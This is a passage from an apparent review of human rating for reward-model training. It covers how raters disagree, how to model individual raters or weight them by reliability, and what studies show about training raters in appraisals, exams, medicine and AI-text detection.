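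Their alternative is a language model with a separate output for each rater, which predicts how that person would label a text. They tested it on seven yes-or-no tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions. The majority of the predicted labels matched the real majority at least as well as the predictions of a model trained on majority labels, so on these tasks a developer who wanted only the majority's answer could keep each rater's labels without making these predictions worse. Disagreement among the predicted labels also tracked real disagreement among raters better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

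In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that a developer should openly choose whose labels count. Any filter for toxic comments will favor some people's judgments over others', and with a majority vote, nobody notices that this choice is being made. Their system also predicts each rater's judgment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women from certain backgrounds, and the system repeatedly draws matching raters and combines their predicted verdicts.

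This system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for it, with 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members in the original dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of raters therefore matters, but no experiment can settle whose view a filter should follow.

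### When raters answer different questions

Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

Suppose a user writes that their father has died and they don't know what to do about his bank accounts. One reply lists the documents the bank will need. The other offers condolences and suggests asking a relative for help. A rater who thinks "helpful" means informative picks the list, and one who thinks it means supportive picks the condolences. The two raters might still agree about which reply is more informative and which is kinder. If so, the developer needs to ask a clearer question, rather than find a better rater or personalize the model.

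Repeating items can't reveal this problem, because each rater will apply the same interpretation again and look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tests of differential item functioning, which come from education and survey research. Applied to an exam, such a test compares students from two groups who have the same overall ability. If one group still does worse on a question, that question probably also measures something else, such as knowledge of baseball in a problem about averages.

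For raters, the developer could ask whether each reply is informative, supportive and helpful, then compare the groups on replies that they described in the same way on the other two questions. Here is an invented result:

| Replies that both groups call | Group 1 says "helpful" | Group 2 says "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Informative but not supportive | 80% | 40% |
| Supportive but not informative | 40% | 80% |

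If there are equally many replies of each kind, both groups call 60% of them helpful, so they look equally severe. The difference appears only when their ratings of similar replies are compared. The developer has to know which groups to compare, or find them in the data. Even then, the groups may understand "helpful" differently, or they may understand it alike but care about different things. One way to find out is to give all raters the same definition and see whether the gap closes.

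Sachdeva and Boudol used a related method on language models that rated hateful comments. They added a term to the many-facet Rasch model for how much a rater's severity on one question departs from that rater's severity in general. All the models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers predicted. From reading the largest disagreements with people, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models took the questions about extreme content more literally than people did, but used the overall label more broadly. (A single correction per question would miss the invented example above, because the differences cancel out.)

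Tighter definitions can make raters agree more but make their ratings less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who wanted high agreement on how violent television shows were. They achieved high agreement, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* at the same level of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Ways to tell the cases apart

Showing raters the same pairs twice would distinguish the distracted rater in the toast example from the three minority raters. The distracted rater would make the same choice both times on only 52% of pairs, while the minority raters would do so on all of them. A consistent rater can still be making the same mistake each time, so the developer also needs some questions with checkable answers, such as whether a toast gets the couple's names right. If the minority raters do as well as everyone else on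 these, carelessness probably doesn't explain their other choices.

Another approach is to let the model include several groups of raters, each with its own standard. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward model with $K$ of them:

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the score that group $k$ would give, and $w_k(x)$ is the group's share of the labels for prompt $x$. The developer chooses the number of groups, $K$. For the toasts, two groups with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 would fit the labels perfectly.

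The labels on any one contested pair could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from a single group whose members each pick the funny toast 70% of the time. The developer can tell which by looking at each rater's labels across all 40 contested pairs. With one group, each rater would pick the funny toast in about 28 of them. With two, seven raters pick it every time and three never do.

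Even after raters are sorted into groups, someone has to decide whose answer to use. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) sorts raters into schools of thought by their answers to all the questions, because the usual three or five labels per question are too few to show how opinion divides. It then estimates each school's answer and considers using either the most expert school's or the largest school's. It uses the largest school's, on the grounds that its tasks are simple enough for the mainstream view to be right. For wedding toasts, this would bring back the majority's answer. Raters can also end up in the same group because they make the same mistake, not because they share a taste.

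Developers can also ask raters how they think other people would answer. *Thesis Proposal* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) describes work in which raters said whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people of other political leanings. A rater who disagrees with the other side but correctly predicts its answer has probably understood the comment and holds a different view of it. Of the political groups in the paper's analysis, Republicans agreed least among themselves and Independents most, so raters with the same political affiliation may still judge comments by different standards.

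### Two studies that try to separate error from opinion

Asking raters for their reasons gives the most direct evidence. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed a dataset called VariErr. Four people had labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down why. Two months later, the same four judged everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

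This means a label can count as an error either because it departs from the group's consensus or because the rater who gave it later rejects it. According to the researchers' models, a typical rater departed from the consensus on about 18% of labels but later rejected only about 7% of their own. That suggests many departures weren't slips, although with four raters the 7% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%. Raters can also misread an item the same way twice, and so fail to reject a mistaken label.

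Chew and colleagues then examined who accepted whose labels. The variance that their model could attribute to a source divides as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the person judging was | 49% |
| The sentence pair | 40% |
| The particular pairing of author and judge | 10% |
| Who wrote the label | 1% |

They conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one. But by their own test, that would require the last two sources to be much larger than the sentence pair's share, and they are much smaller. The largest source is strictness, and people can differ in strictness while agreeing about what is true. The pairings also include people judging their own work, so part of the 10% may come from raters finding their own reasoning convincing. Chew and colleagues caution, rightly it seems, that a stable pattern of who agrees with whom could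 also come from a shared shortcut or from differences in expertise.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a developer skips this work and just removes the raters with the lowest reliability scores. The test needed datasets that still included known spammers, and only two of 22 candidates were suitable. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 conversations from DICES, and the original researchers had flagged 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 MTurk workers answered 16 questions about their working lives, and 40 were flagged. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE, by average kappa with the other raters, and by CrowdTruth, a method that penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items.

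For the MTurk survey, removing nobody classified about 81% of raters correctly, and no method ever did better. MACE and kappa did slightly better than removing nobody on DICES, as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters. Once a method removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings generally moved away from those of the genuine raters. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest, even though it allows for ambiguity.

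The methods failed partly because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with other people more often than an honest person with unusual views does. The list of spammers came from earlier quality checks, which may have missed some spammers or flagged honest people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

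### What a reward model learns from raters with different aims

A developer who gives every rater equal weight still has to combine their aims somehow. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when a reward model is trained on pooled comparisons with no record of who made them or why. They call the missing information "hidden context".

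Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and find information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, slightly annoying. Say each of them loses 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grants, while each of the other 20% gains 10 points. On average, mentioning the grants is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But the preference labels record only which reply each student prefers, not how much it matters to them. Since 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grants, the reward model gives replies that do so a lower score.

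Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited data on all possible pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An output's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other outputs:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{b}P(a\text{ preferred to }b)$$

where $M$ is the number of outputs. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. And because voters can sometimes gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences, raters could too.

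Researchers used a dataset from Anthropic to test the effect of pooling comparisons that raters had made with different aims. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Matches raters on helpfulness |
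|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, pooled | 25% | 68% |

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. The reply itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the pooled set. In one version, scoring replies by the bottom of their range reduced the preference for harmful replies to 13%, while agreement with raters on helpfulness was 66%.

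This method can show that something is missing from the data, but not what. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as hidden context too, so a wide range of scores could mean that raters have different aims or that they are careless. Ordinary reward models don't even show that raters disagree. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two replies when raters agreed which was better, and 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

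### Which tasks suit reliability scores?

Reliability scores suit questions that careful, informed people would come to agree on, such as whether a program runs or a quotation is genuine. Kraus and Kroll put tasks on a scale. One end covers things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, where a different answer is a mistake. The middle covers judgments that a guideline can mostly define, such as what a photograph shows, where a developer can score raters on the clear cases. The other end covers judgments that draw on a person's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. A low score on these judgments may show only that the rater holds a minority view.

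The method used to combine ratings tends to matter most where it is least safe to assume a single correct answer. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compared several such methods. On ConvAbuse, a dataset about abusive messages to chatbots on which raters mostly agreed, every method ranked the AI systems in a similar order. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons on which raters were seldom unanimous, some methods produced more stable rankings than others when the set of raters changed.

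Most requests to a chatbot involve both fact and taste, so a single reliability score for "which reply is better?" mixes the two. A developer can ask separately whether either reply contains a mistake and which one the rater would rather receive. Accuracy on the first question is a good reason to give a rater's answers to it more weight. For the second, it makes sense to remove only people who don't read the replies or who contradict themselves. The money saved by not estimating accuracy on the second question could pay for more raters per item. In simulations based on five datasets, Pandita and Homan found that 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough to compare two AI models against the full spread of human answers, provided that more than ten people rated each item.

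## Does training raters work?

Training can make people judge more accurately, but many studies show only that it makes them agree with each other more. In the most promising method, raters practice on examples and find out immediately whether they were right. Few experiments have tried this with people who rate AI outputs, and most of those tested the raters in the same session as the training.

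### What training can change

Training may improve one aspect of a rater's work and leave another untouched. Suppose experts score three replies out of 10, and two raters then score the same replies:

| | Experts | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Reply B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Reply C | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Dana is severe and scores all three replies 2 points too low, but ranks them correctly. Eli's average score is right, but Eli wrongly ranks reply A above reply B. If the developer turns these scores into preference labels, Dana gets all three comparisons right and Eli gets two. Training that corrected Dana's severity would make Dana's scores more accurate without changing any preference labels.

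Researchers who study staff appraisals therefore distinguish several kinds of accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy is the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores, calculated for each criterion and then averaged. It is 1 for Dana and 0.5 for Eli. For preference labels, this kind of accuracy matters more than getting the average score right.

Training can also change agreement and self-consistency, and any of these gains may fade after a few weeks.

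### The main kinds of training

The oldest approach is error training, which warns raters about common bad habits. A trainer might describe leniency (scoring everything too high) or the halo effect (letting one strong impression decide the score on every criterion), show what such ratings look like and ask raters to avoid them.

Error training teaches raters to avoid suspicious patterns of scores, but those patterns may be correct. If a reply is excellent on every criterion, a rater who spreads out the scores to avoid a halo effect makes them less accurate. By the mid-1980s, experiments had shown that error training reduced the habits it targeted but had virtually no effect on accuracy. Similarly, warning raters about favoring long replies may lead some to choose the shorter reply even when the longer one is better.

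A second approach is to explain the criteria before raters see any work. Raters for a chatbot might learn that "helpful" means useful for the user's request, and that politeness is scored separately. This can keep raters from interpreting the criteria differently, but it doesn't show them how good a reply has to be to earn a 4 instead of a 3.

The psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed a third approach, frame-of-reference training, in 1981. It tries to give raters a shared standard through practice:

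1. The trainer explains each criterion and describes poor, average and excellent work.
2. Raters score an example, such as a reply about getting red wine out of a wool carpet.
3. They see the scores that experts gave and the reasons for them. A rater who gave high marks to the reply that recommends bleach learns that bleach damages wool.
4. The group discusses the differences and repeats the exercise with new examples.

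### Evidence from staff appraisals

Woehr and Huffcutt reviewed this research in *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994). They compared these three approaches and a fourth, which trains people to observe behavior more carefully. They looked at how each affected halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy.

Frame-of-reference training has the best record on accuracy. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated the earlier review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that the method works. Borman's differential accuracy seemed to improve most, along with behavioral accuracy, which concerns what the person being rated did. That is encouraging for preference labels, which depend on telling better work from worse.

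Training might help by giving raters a shared standard. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, expected such a standard to help people remember what they had observed as well as rate it. In this experiment with 174 people, those who received the training gave more accurate ratings.

Practice may improve raters' accuracy more than teaching them the standards does. Another experiment tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately, against a more demanding control group than usual. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings strengthened the effect. Teaching the standards made raters agree more but didn't make them more accurate, so a developer who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the teaching had improved accuracy.

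### Evidence from exams and medicine

Training seems to make each exam rater more consistent without making them all equally strict. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters who marked essays for an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. They scored overlapping sets from a collection of 60 essays before and after training.

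Before training, the inexperienced raters were generally more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterward, the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Consistency here means how closely a rater's scores fit a Rasch model. This isn't quite self-consistency, because no rater had to score the same essay twice under the same conditions.

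Bijani and Khabiri (2018) found a similar benefit in speaking tests. Twenty raters scored 200 test takers before and after a training program. Their ratings became less biased and more consistent, and the inexperienced raters improved more. Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from repeating the task.

Controlled studies in medicine have been less encouraging. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a 2014 study by Weitz and colleagues, who divided 21 physicians into a trained and an untrained group. The trained group attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored four videos of students examining patients and discussed their scores. Four days later, both groups scored videos of 242 students, and the researchers compared their scores with those of an expert panel. The trained physicians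 were stricter than the untrained ones but not measurably more accurate.

Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then assessed trainees' stitching and knot tying using four scoring forms. The training had no significant effect on the forms' performance. Maniar also checked agreement again after a delay, which few of these studies did.

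*Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports a before-and-after study of raters who scored how well junior doctors taught large groups. After training, exact agreement with an expert improved by 36%, and reliability between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64. When the raters went on to score the full study, differences between them accounted for only 2.1% of the variance. The study had no untrained group, but practice alone seems unlikely to explain the gain, because the raters' scores had almost nothing in common at first.

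The medical evidence is also thin. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) searched seven databases for prospective studies of training for physicians who evaluate trainees, and found only 14 that met its criteria.

### Evidence from text labeling

Labeling text is closer to the work of AI raters, but most of this research measures only agreement. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined 346 agreement rates from 96 studies in which people identified the meanings of words or transcribed intonation and pronunciation. Seven factors influenced agreement, including whether people received training and how intensive it was. Others included the number of categories they chose from and the number of people on the project.

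We can't tell from these results how much the training itself helped, because projects that pay for long training may also write better instructions or hire more careful people. Many reports gave so little detail about the training that Bayerl and Paul had to judge its intensity from phrases such as "well-trained annotators". Where a report gave the length, they counted anything from two days to several months as intensive.

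*Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) describes an example of intensive training. Over a month, ten people labeled 50 documents, discussed their disagreements and helped revise the guidelines, then repeated the process with two more sets of 50. Kappa rose from 0.67 on the first set to 0.72 on the second and 0.88 on the third.

The people, the guidelines and the documents all changed between rounds, so any of them could have contributed to the rise in agreement. After the training, only one person labeled each document, so nobody could check whether the high agreement lasted.

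### Why the results differ

A study without a control group can make useless training look effective. Suppose a developer retrains everyone who scores below 80% on a 20-item test. A rater who is right 75% of the time has a 41% chance of passing each time. If 100 such raters fail, attend a course that teaches them nothing and take a new test, about 41 will pass. The developer could detect this by giving both tests to a comparison group that doesn't take the course.

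Small trials have the opposite problem, because they can miss a useful effect. Researchers often express an effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. A moderate effect of 0.5 therefore takes about 64 people per group. With two equal groups, a trial of 47 surgeons would reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or more, and a study of 21 physicians only effects of about 1.3. The medical trials count against very large gains but not against moderate ones.

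Raters also start with different levels of skill. Surgeons have watched people tie knots for years, so an hour or two of training may add little, while a newcomer who has misunderstood the scale can improve quickly. This is consistent with Bijani and Khabiri's study, in which inexperienced raters improved more.

Most raters of AI outputs probably have more to learn than professional exam raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large testing companies use highly trained raters, many of whom make a career of rating, and that some research finds few large rater effects among them. AI developers often hire raters from crowdsourcing sites or for short projects. These raters may benefit more from training, but they may also leave before the developer has recovered its cost.

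### Can people learn to recognize AI-written text?

Asking raters whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a convenient test of training because the answer is known. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people on MTurk to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by people or by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Each person rated five texts from one category. Without training, they were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

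Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new people and tried three short kinds of training:

| Training | What raters did first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% |
| Instructions | Read which features of a text help and which mislead | 52% |
| Examples | Judged three texts, seeing the answer and an explanation after each | 55% |
| Comparisons | Did the same with three pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-3 | 53% |

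Only training with examples produced a statistically significant gain ($d$ = 0.25). The gain was about 9 points for stories, 6 for recipes and 2 for news, but none of these was significant on its own. The untrained group came from an earlier round of the study, so differences in who signed up could also have affected the comparison.

An effect of 0.25 looks small partly because the test had only five texts. Guessing on five texts produces scores with a standard deviation of 22 points. The examples raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 points, or 0.25 standard deviations. On a test of 100 texts, the standard deviation from guessing would be only 5 points, so the same gain would be an effect of about 1.1 if people didn't differ in skill. Effect sizes from tests of different lengths therefore can't be compared directly.

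The examples also changed what people looked at. In samples of their explanations, comments about content rose from 25% to 50% of the total, while comments about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. But people also became much more confident. The share of answers marked "definitely" rose from about 50% to 65%, although accuracy rose by less than 6 points.

A more recent experiment gave people more practice and got a larger gain. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages that continued the same text, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant judged 20 pairs, including three attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer after every pair or to get their results only at the end.

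People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. The feedback group's odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, making them 2.7 times as high on the last pair as on the first. The other group did not improve significantly. Nobody explained which clues to use, so people worked them out from the answers alone.

Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Participants who got no feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, and those answers were right less than half the time. Participants who got feedback were usually right when they were highly confident. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, so feedback didn't simply make people more cautious. The UK AI Security Institute suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, but some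 of them might improve with practice.

We can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference in gains came from the amount of practice. Comparing two passages may be easier than judging one, and the participants, languages and AI models differed too. Neither study asked people to choose the better of two replies, which requires weighing several qualities at once.

### Training people to match the algorithm

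Every RLHF method assumes some formula for how people choose, and researchers usually try to find a formula that describes people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead used training to try to make people's choices fit the formula.

Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple computer game. Each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 50. Consider two invented clips:

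- In clip A, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, for a total of 0 points.
- In clip B, it makes three moves straight toward the goal, for a total of −3 points.

One formula, partial return, counts only the points earned during the clip, so A scores higher. The other, regret, measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible play. If heading straight for the goal was best, B has a regret of 0. A has a regret of 3, because the vehicle is 3 points ahead but has six more moves to make than after B. Both formulas turn a difference in scores into a probability as the Bradley–Terry model does. Here, partial return predicts that people will choose A 95% of the time, and regret predicts that they will choose B 95% of the time.

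The researchers randomly assigned people to learn one of these rules or neither, with ten people in each group. The trained groups learned to calculate the relevant quantity, studied a worked example and practiced with feedback. Then everyone compared 50 pairs of clips. Both kinds of training moved people's choices significantly closer to the intended formula.

Training people to use regret led to reward models that more often produced nearly optimal play, but training them to use partial return made the results worse than no training. People can therefore follow the developer's rule more faithfully and still provide less useful data. The researchers' explanation is that partial-return labels may not contain enough information to determine the right rewards. They conclude that all the training produced better reward models, but the partial-return result contradicts this.

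Changing only the question had a smaller effect. In a separate experiment with nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well choices matched regret. Changing the question takes almost no effort, so a developer might try it before designing a course.

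All these groups are very small. The statistical tests compare individual choices, and choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the results are less certain than the reported significance suggests. The researchers also replaced participants who failed comprehension or attention checks. If the harder training caused more people to fail, those who remained may have been unusually capable.

Most chatbot raters judge a single reply, where it makes little difference which of the two formulas is used. The distinction would matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where a rater might have to choose between an agent that has already produced something useful and one that has spent its time on sensible preparation.

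### Learning by doing

Raters might also improve just by working. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people (psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents) who labeled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each rater labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again.

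Raters' agreement on which of 20 influence techniques appeared in the dialogues barely changed, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.319 to 0.327. Raters spent 11% less time per dialogue, but they had seen those dialogues before. They also felt significantly more competent and confident by the end.

The experts' answers became more detailed, listing an average of 3.3 possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.3, while the other raters' lists hardly changed. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as growing competence, but there were no correct answers to compare with, so the longer lists could contain better observations or just more guesses. Clark and colleagues found that short training raised confidence much more than accuracy, which is a reason not to rely on the raters' own sense of improvement.

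### What if everyone learns the same mistake?

Training can make raters agree by teaching them all the same shortcut. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Any two of them agree on 58% of comparisons, and their majority vote is right 78% of the time. They then take a course that teaches them to pick the reply that cites more sources, a rule that is also right 70% of the time. Now they always agree, but each rater is no more accurate than before, and their majority vote is right only 70% of the time. A developer who measured agreement would call the course a success, and a latent-class model would estimate that all three raters were nearly perfect.

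Several of the studies above show that higher agreement does not always mean higher accuracy. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the people who agreed most had read instructions and then judged stories, and they were right only 50% of the time. People who practiced on examples agreed less about stories but were right 57% of the time. Agreement was close to zero in both groups, so this is weak evidence by itself. In Weitz's study, the physicians who attended the workshop were stricter than the others but not measurably closer to the experts.

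Feedback based on correct answers can weaken a shortcut that raters share. Milička and colleagues asked participants to identify the human-written passage in each pair and to say which passage was easier to read. Without feedback, participants' odds of being right were about eight times as high when they found the human-written passage easier to read. They seem to have assumed that people write more readable text. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4, so they apparently relied on this assumption less.

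Developers can test a course by randomly assigning raters to take it or to join a control group, then giving both groups questions with known answers that didn't appear in the lessons. Some of these questions should be cases where the likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a reply that cites many irrelevant sources. If the course raises agreement among raters but not their accuracy, it has probably taught them a shared habit rather than better judgment.

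A large developer could afford such a trial. Suppose untrained raters' true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The developer would need just under 80 raters in each group, each judging 50 gold items, to detect a 5-point gain.

If the people who designed the course also wrote the test's answer key, raters who have learned the designers' opinions will score well. People who had no part in the course should therefore write the key, using evidence that others can check.

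Questions of taste have no answer key that could show whether training improved raters or taught them the developer's opinions. Training for raters who compare wedding toasts can reasonably teach them to read both toasts to the end and check the names. If it also teaches them to prefer funny toasts to sentimental ones, their ratings will repeat a preference that the developer could have written down as a rule without paying raters.

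### How long does the gain last?

The studies provide little evidence on whether the effects of training last. Weitz and colleagues waited four days, but they had found no gain to track. Milička and colleagues tested people during a single session. In an article about language tests, Eckes cites research in which differences in severity between raters remained after specific training and, in some groups of raters, persisted for three years. This suggests that one course is unlikely to remove such differences permanently. Markiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters became less self-consistent over time.

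Testing companies keep checking their raters after training them. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes good practice at these companies. Raters learn from scored examples with explanatory notes and must qualify before they start. Afterward, the company has two people score some of the same responses to measure agreement. It can also mix in responses that experts have already scored to see whether raters remain accurate.

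A developer can detect a decline in accuracy much sooner across a whole team than in one rater. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 gold judgments from before the decline and 1,100 from after it. One rater might take months to provide these, but a team of 55 could provide them if each rater judged 20 gold items in each period.

Training can also go out of date as AI models change. Clark and colleagues' untrained raters correctly distinguished GPT-2's text from human text 58% of the time, but only 50% of the time for GPT-3. A rater who has learned to spot one model's patterns may do no better than a beginner if the next model's text lacks them. Developers therefore need new practice examples for each model, just as they need new gold items.

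### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

Irving and Askell ask whether good judgment carries over between subjects. If it does, a developer could train raters on questions with known answers and then trust them on questions without known answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They taught people a rule, either partial return or regret, in the vehicle game and then had them compare clips from a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. In the new game, the choices of people who had learned partial return fit that rule significantly better than the control group's did. People who had learned regret showed no such difference.

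The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring, and the participants who did it reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. But training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's choices already fit regret fairly well, and better than the trained group's choices fit partial return.

Reward models trained on the new game's labels improved after raters received either kind of training, even though regret training hadn't measurably changed how well raters' choices fit the formula. With only ten people in each group, this could easily be luck. Applying a points rule from one simple game to another is also a much smaller step than applying good judgment about computer code to medical advice.

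Rating skill may not carry over between languages, though some developers assume it does. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI replies sound to native speakers of 47 languages, gave its expert raters practice tests with English examples. These tests can show whether a rater understands the instructions, but a rater who learns from them what "fluent" means may still miss an awkward phrase in another language, or notice one more readily than in English.

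Rating skill may well be fairly specific. Li and Yu found that even within a single task, judging photographs of smiles, raters' accuracy depended on the set of images. Much of rating also depends on subject knowledge, which a general course can't supply. Habits such as reading both replies fully or looking up doubtful claims seem more likely to carry over, but none of these experiments tests that.

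### Training or selection?

A developer with weak raters can train them or look for better ones. No study described here compares the two directly, but a standard formula from personnel selection shows what the comparison depends on. If the developer hires the applicants who score highest on a test, the expected gain in average accuracy is

$$\text{gain}=i\,r\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of applicants' true accuracy, $r$ is the correlation between their test scores and their true accuracy on the job, and $i$ depends on how selective the developer is. The value of $i$ is 0.80 for hiring the best half and 1.75 for hiring the best tenth.

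If applicants are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 9 points, a 20-item test that closely resembles the job would have a correlation of about 0.66 with true accuracy. Hiring the top-scoring half would then raise average accuracy by just under 5 points, and hiring the top tenth would raise it by about 10. These happen to be roughly the gains that Clark's and Milička's trained groups made. The tasks are too different for a real comparison, but neither selection nor training is obviously better based on these figures.

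Hiring the best half helps less if the test covers a different subject from the job. If true accuracy in the two subjects has a correlation of only 0.3, the gain falls from nearly 5 points to 1.4. Training on the wrong subject may help just as little, so the developer needs test or practice items from the actual work.

Selection works best when many people apply and they differ a lot. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) gives evidence that the choice of raters can matter greatly even when everyone has the same instructions. Five raters worked on the same task in different combinations, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches. The researchers attribute this mainly to who was rating, not to the content. But alpha measures agreement, not accuracy, so a developer who kept the pair that agreed most might have found the two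 most accurate raters or the two with the most similar views.

Training has an advantage over selection and majority voting when nearly everyone lacks the same knowledge. If all the applicants are guessing, as Clark and colleagues' untrained raters seemed to be, there are no good ones to select, and a majority vote among them will be right only half the time. In that study, practice on three examples added 50 cents to a payment of $1.25, which would be a tiny cost per label for a rater who judges hundreds of outputs.

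Developers often both train raters and screen them. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, gave raters individual reports on their errors and held group discussions. It then let raters start work only if they agreed with experts often enough. *MENLO* held live training sessions, set a pass mark of 80% and retrained anyone who fell short. Both procedures seem sensible, but neither shows whether the final raters were good because of the training or because the weaker ones had left or had a second chance to pass.

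A developer could measure the effect of training by testing every applicant, training all but a randomly chosen group, and then giving everyone a different test. The remaining group would be trained after the second test. The first test shows how much selection alone would achieve, and the difference between the groups' improvements shows how much training adds. The results would also show who benefits. If the weakest applicants catch up after an hour of practice, rejecting them based on the first test would lose capable raters.

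## What changes when a reward model trusts some raters more than others?

In most published tests, giving reliable raters more influence improves the trained model by a few points on automatic benchmarks. The gains are uneven, and much of the improvement seems to come from leaving out doubtful comparisons.

### Four ways to use a reliability estimate

Suppose three raters compare replies A and B. One prefers A, and a developer estimates that rater's discrimination at 2. The other two prefer B, and the developer estimates their discrimination at 0.5 each. If every vote counts equally, A gets one of the three votes, and the Bradley–Terry model fits best when A scores 0.69 lower than B.

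The developer could instead use the estimates in one of four ways:

1. Drop the two weak raters. Only the label for A is left. Without other data the score gap would keep growing, because a larger gap always fits a single label better.
2. Infer a cleaner label. If two replies differ in quality by 1, the strong rater is right 88% of the time and each weak rater 62%. Combining the three votes gives a 73% probability that A is better. The developer can train on A as the winner or keep the 73%, which corresponds to a gap of +1.
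3. Weight the loss. If each reliability weight equals the rater's discrimination, A has two of the three units of weight, and the best-fitting gap is +0.69.
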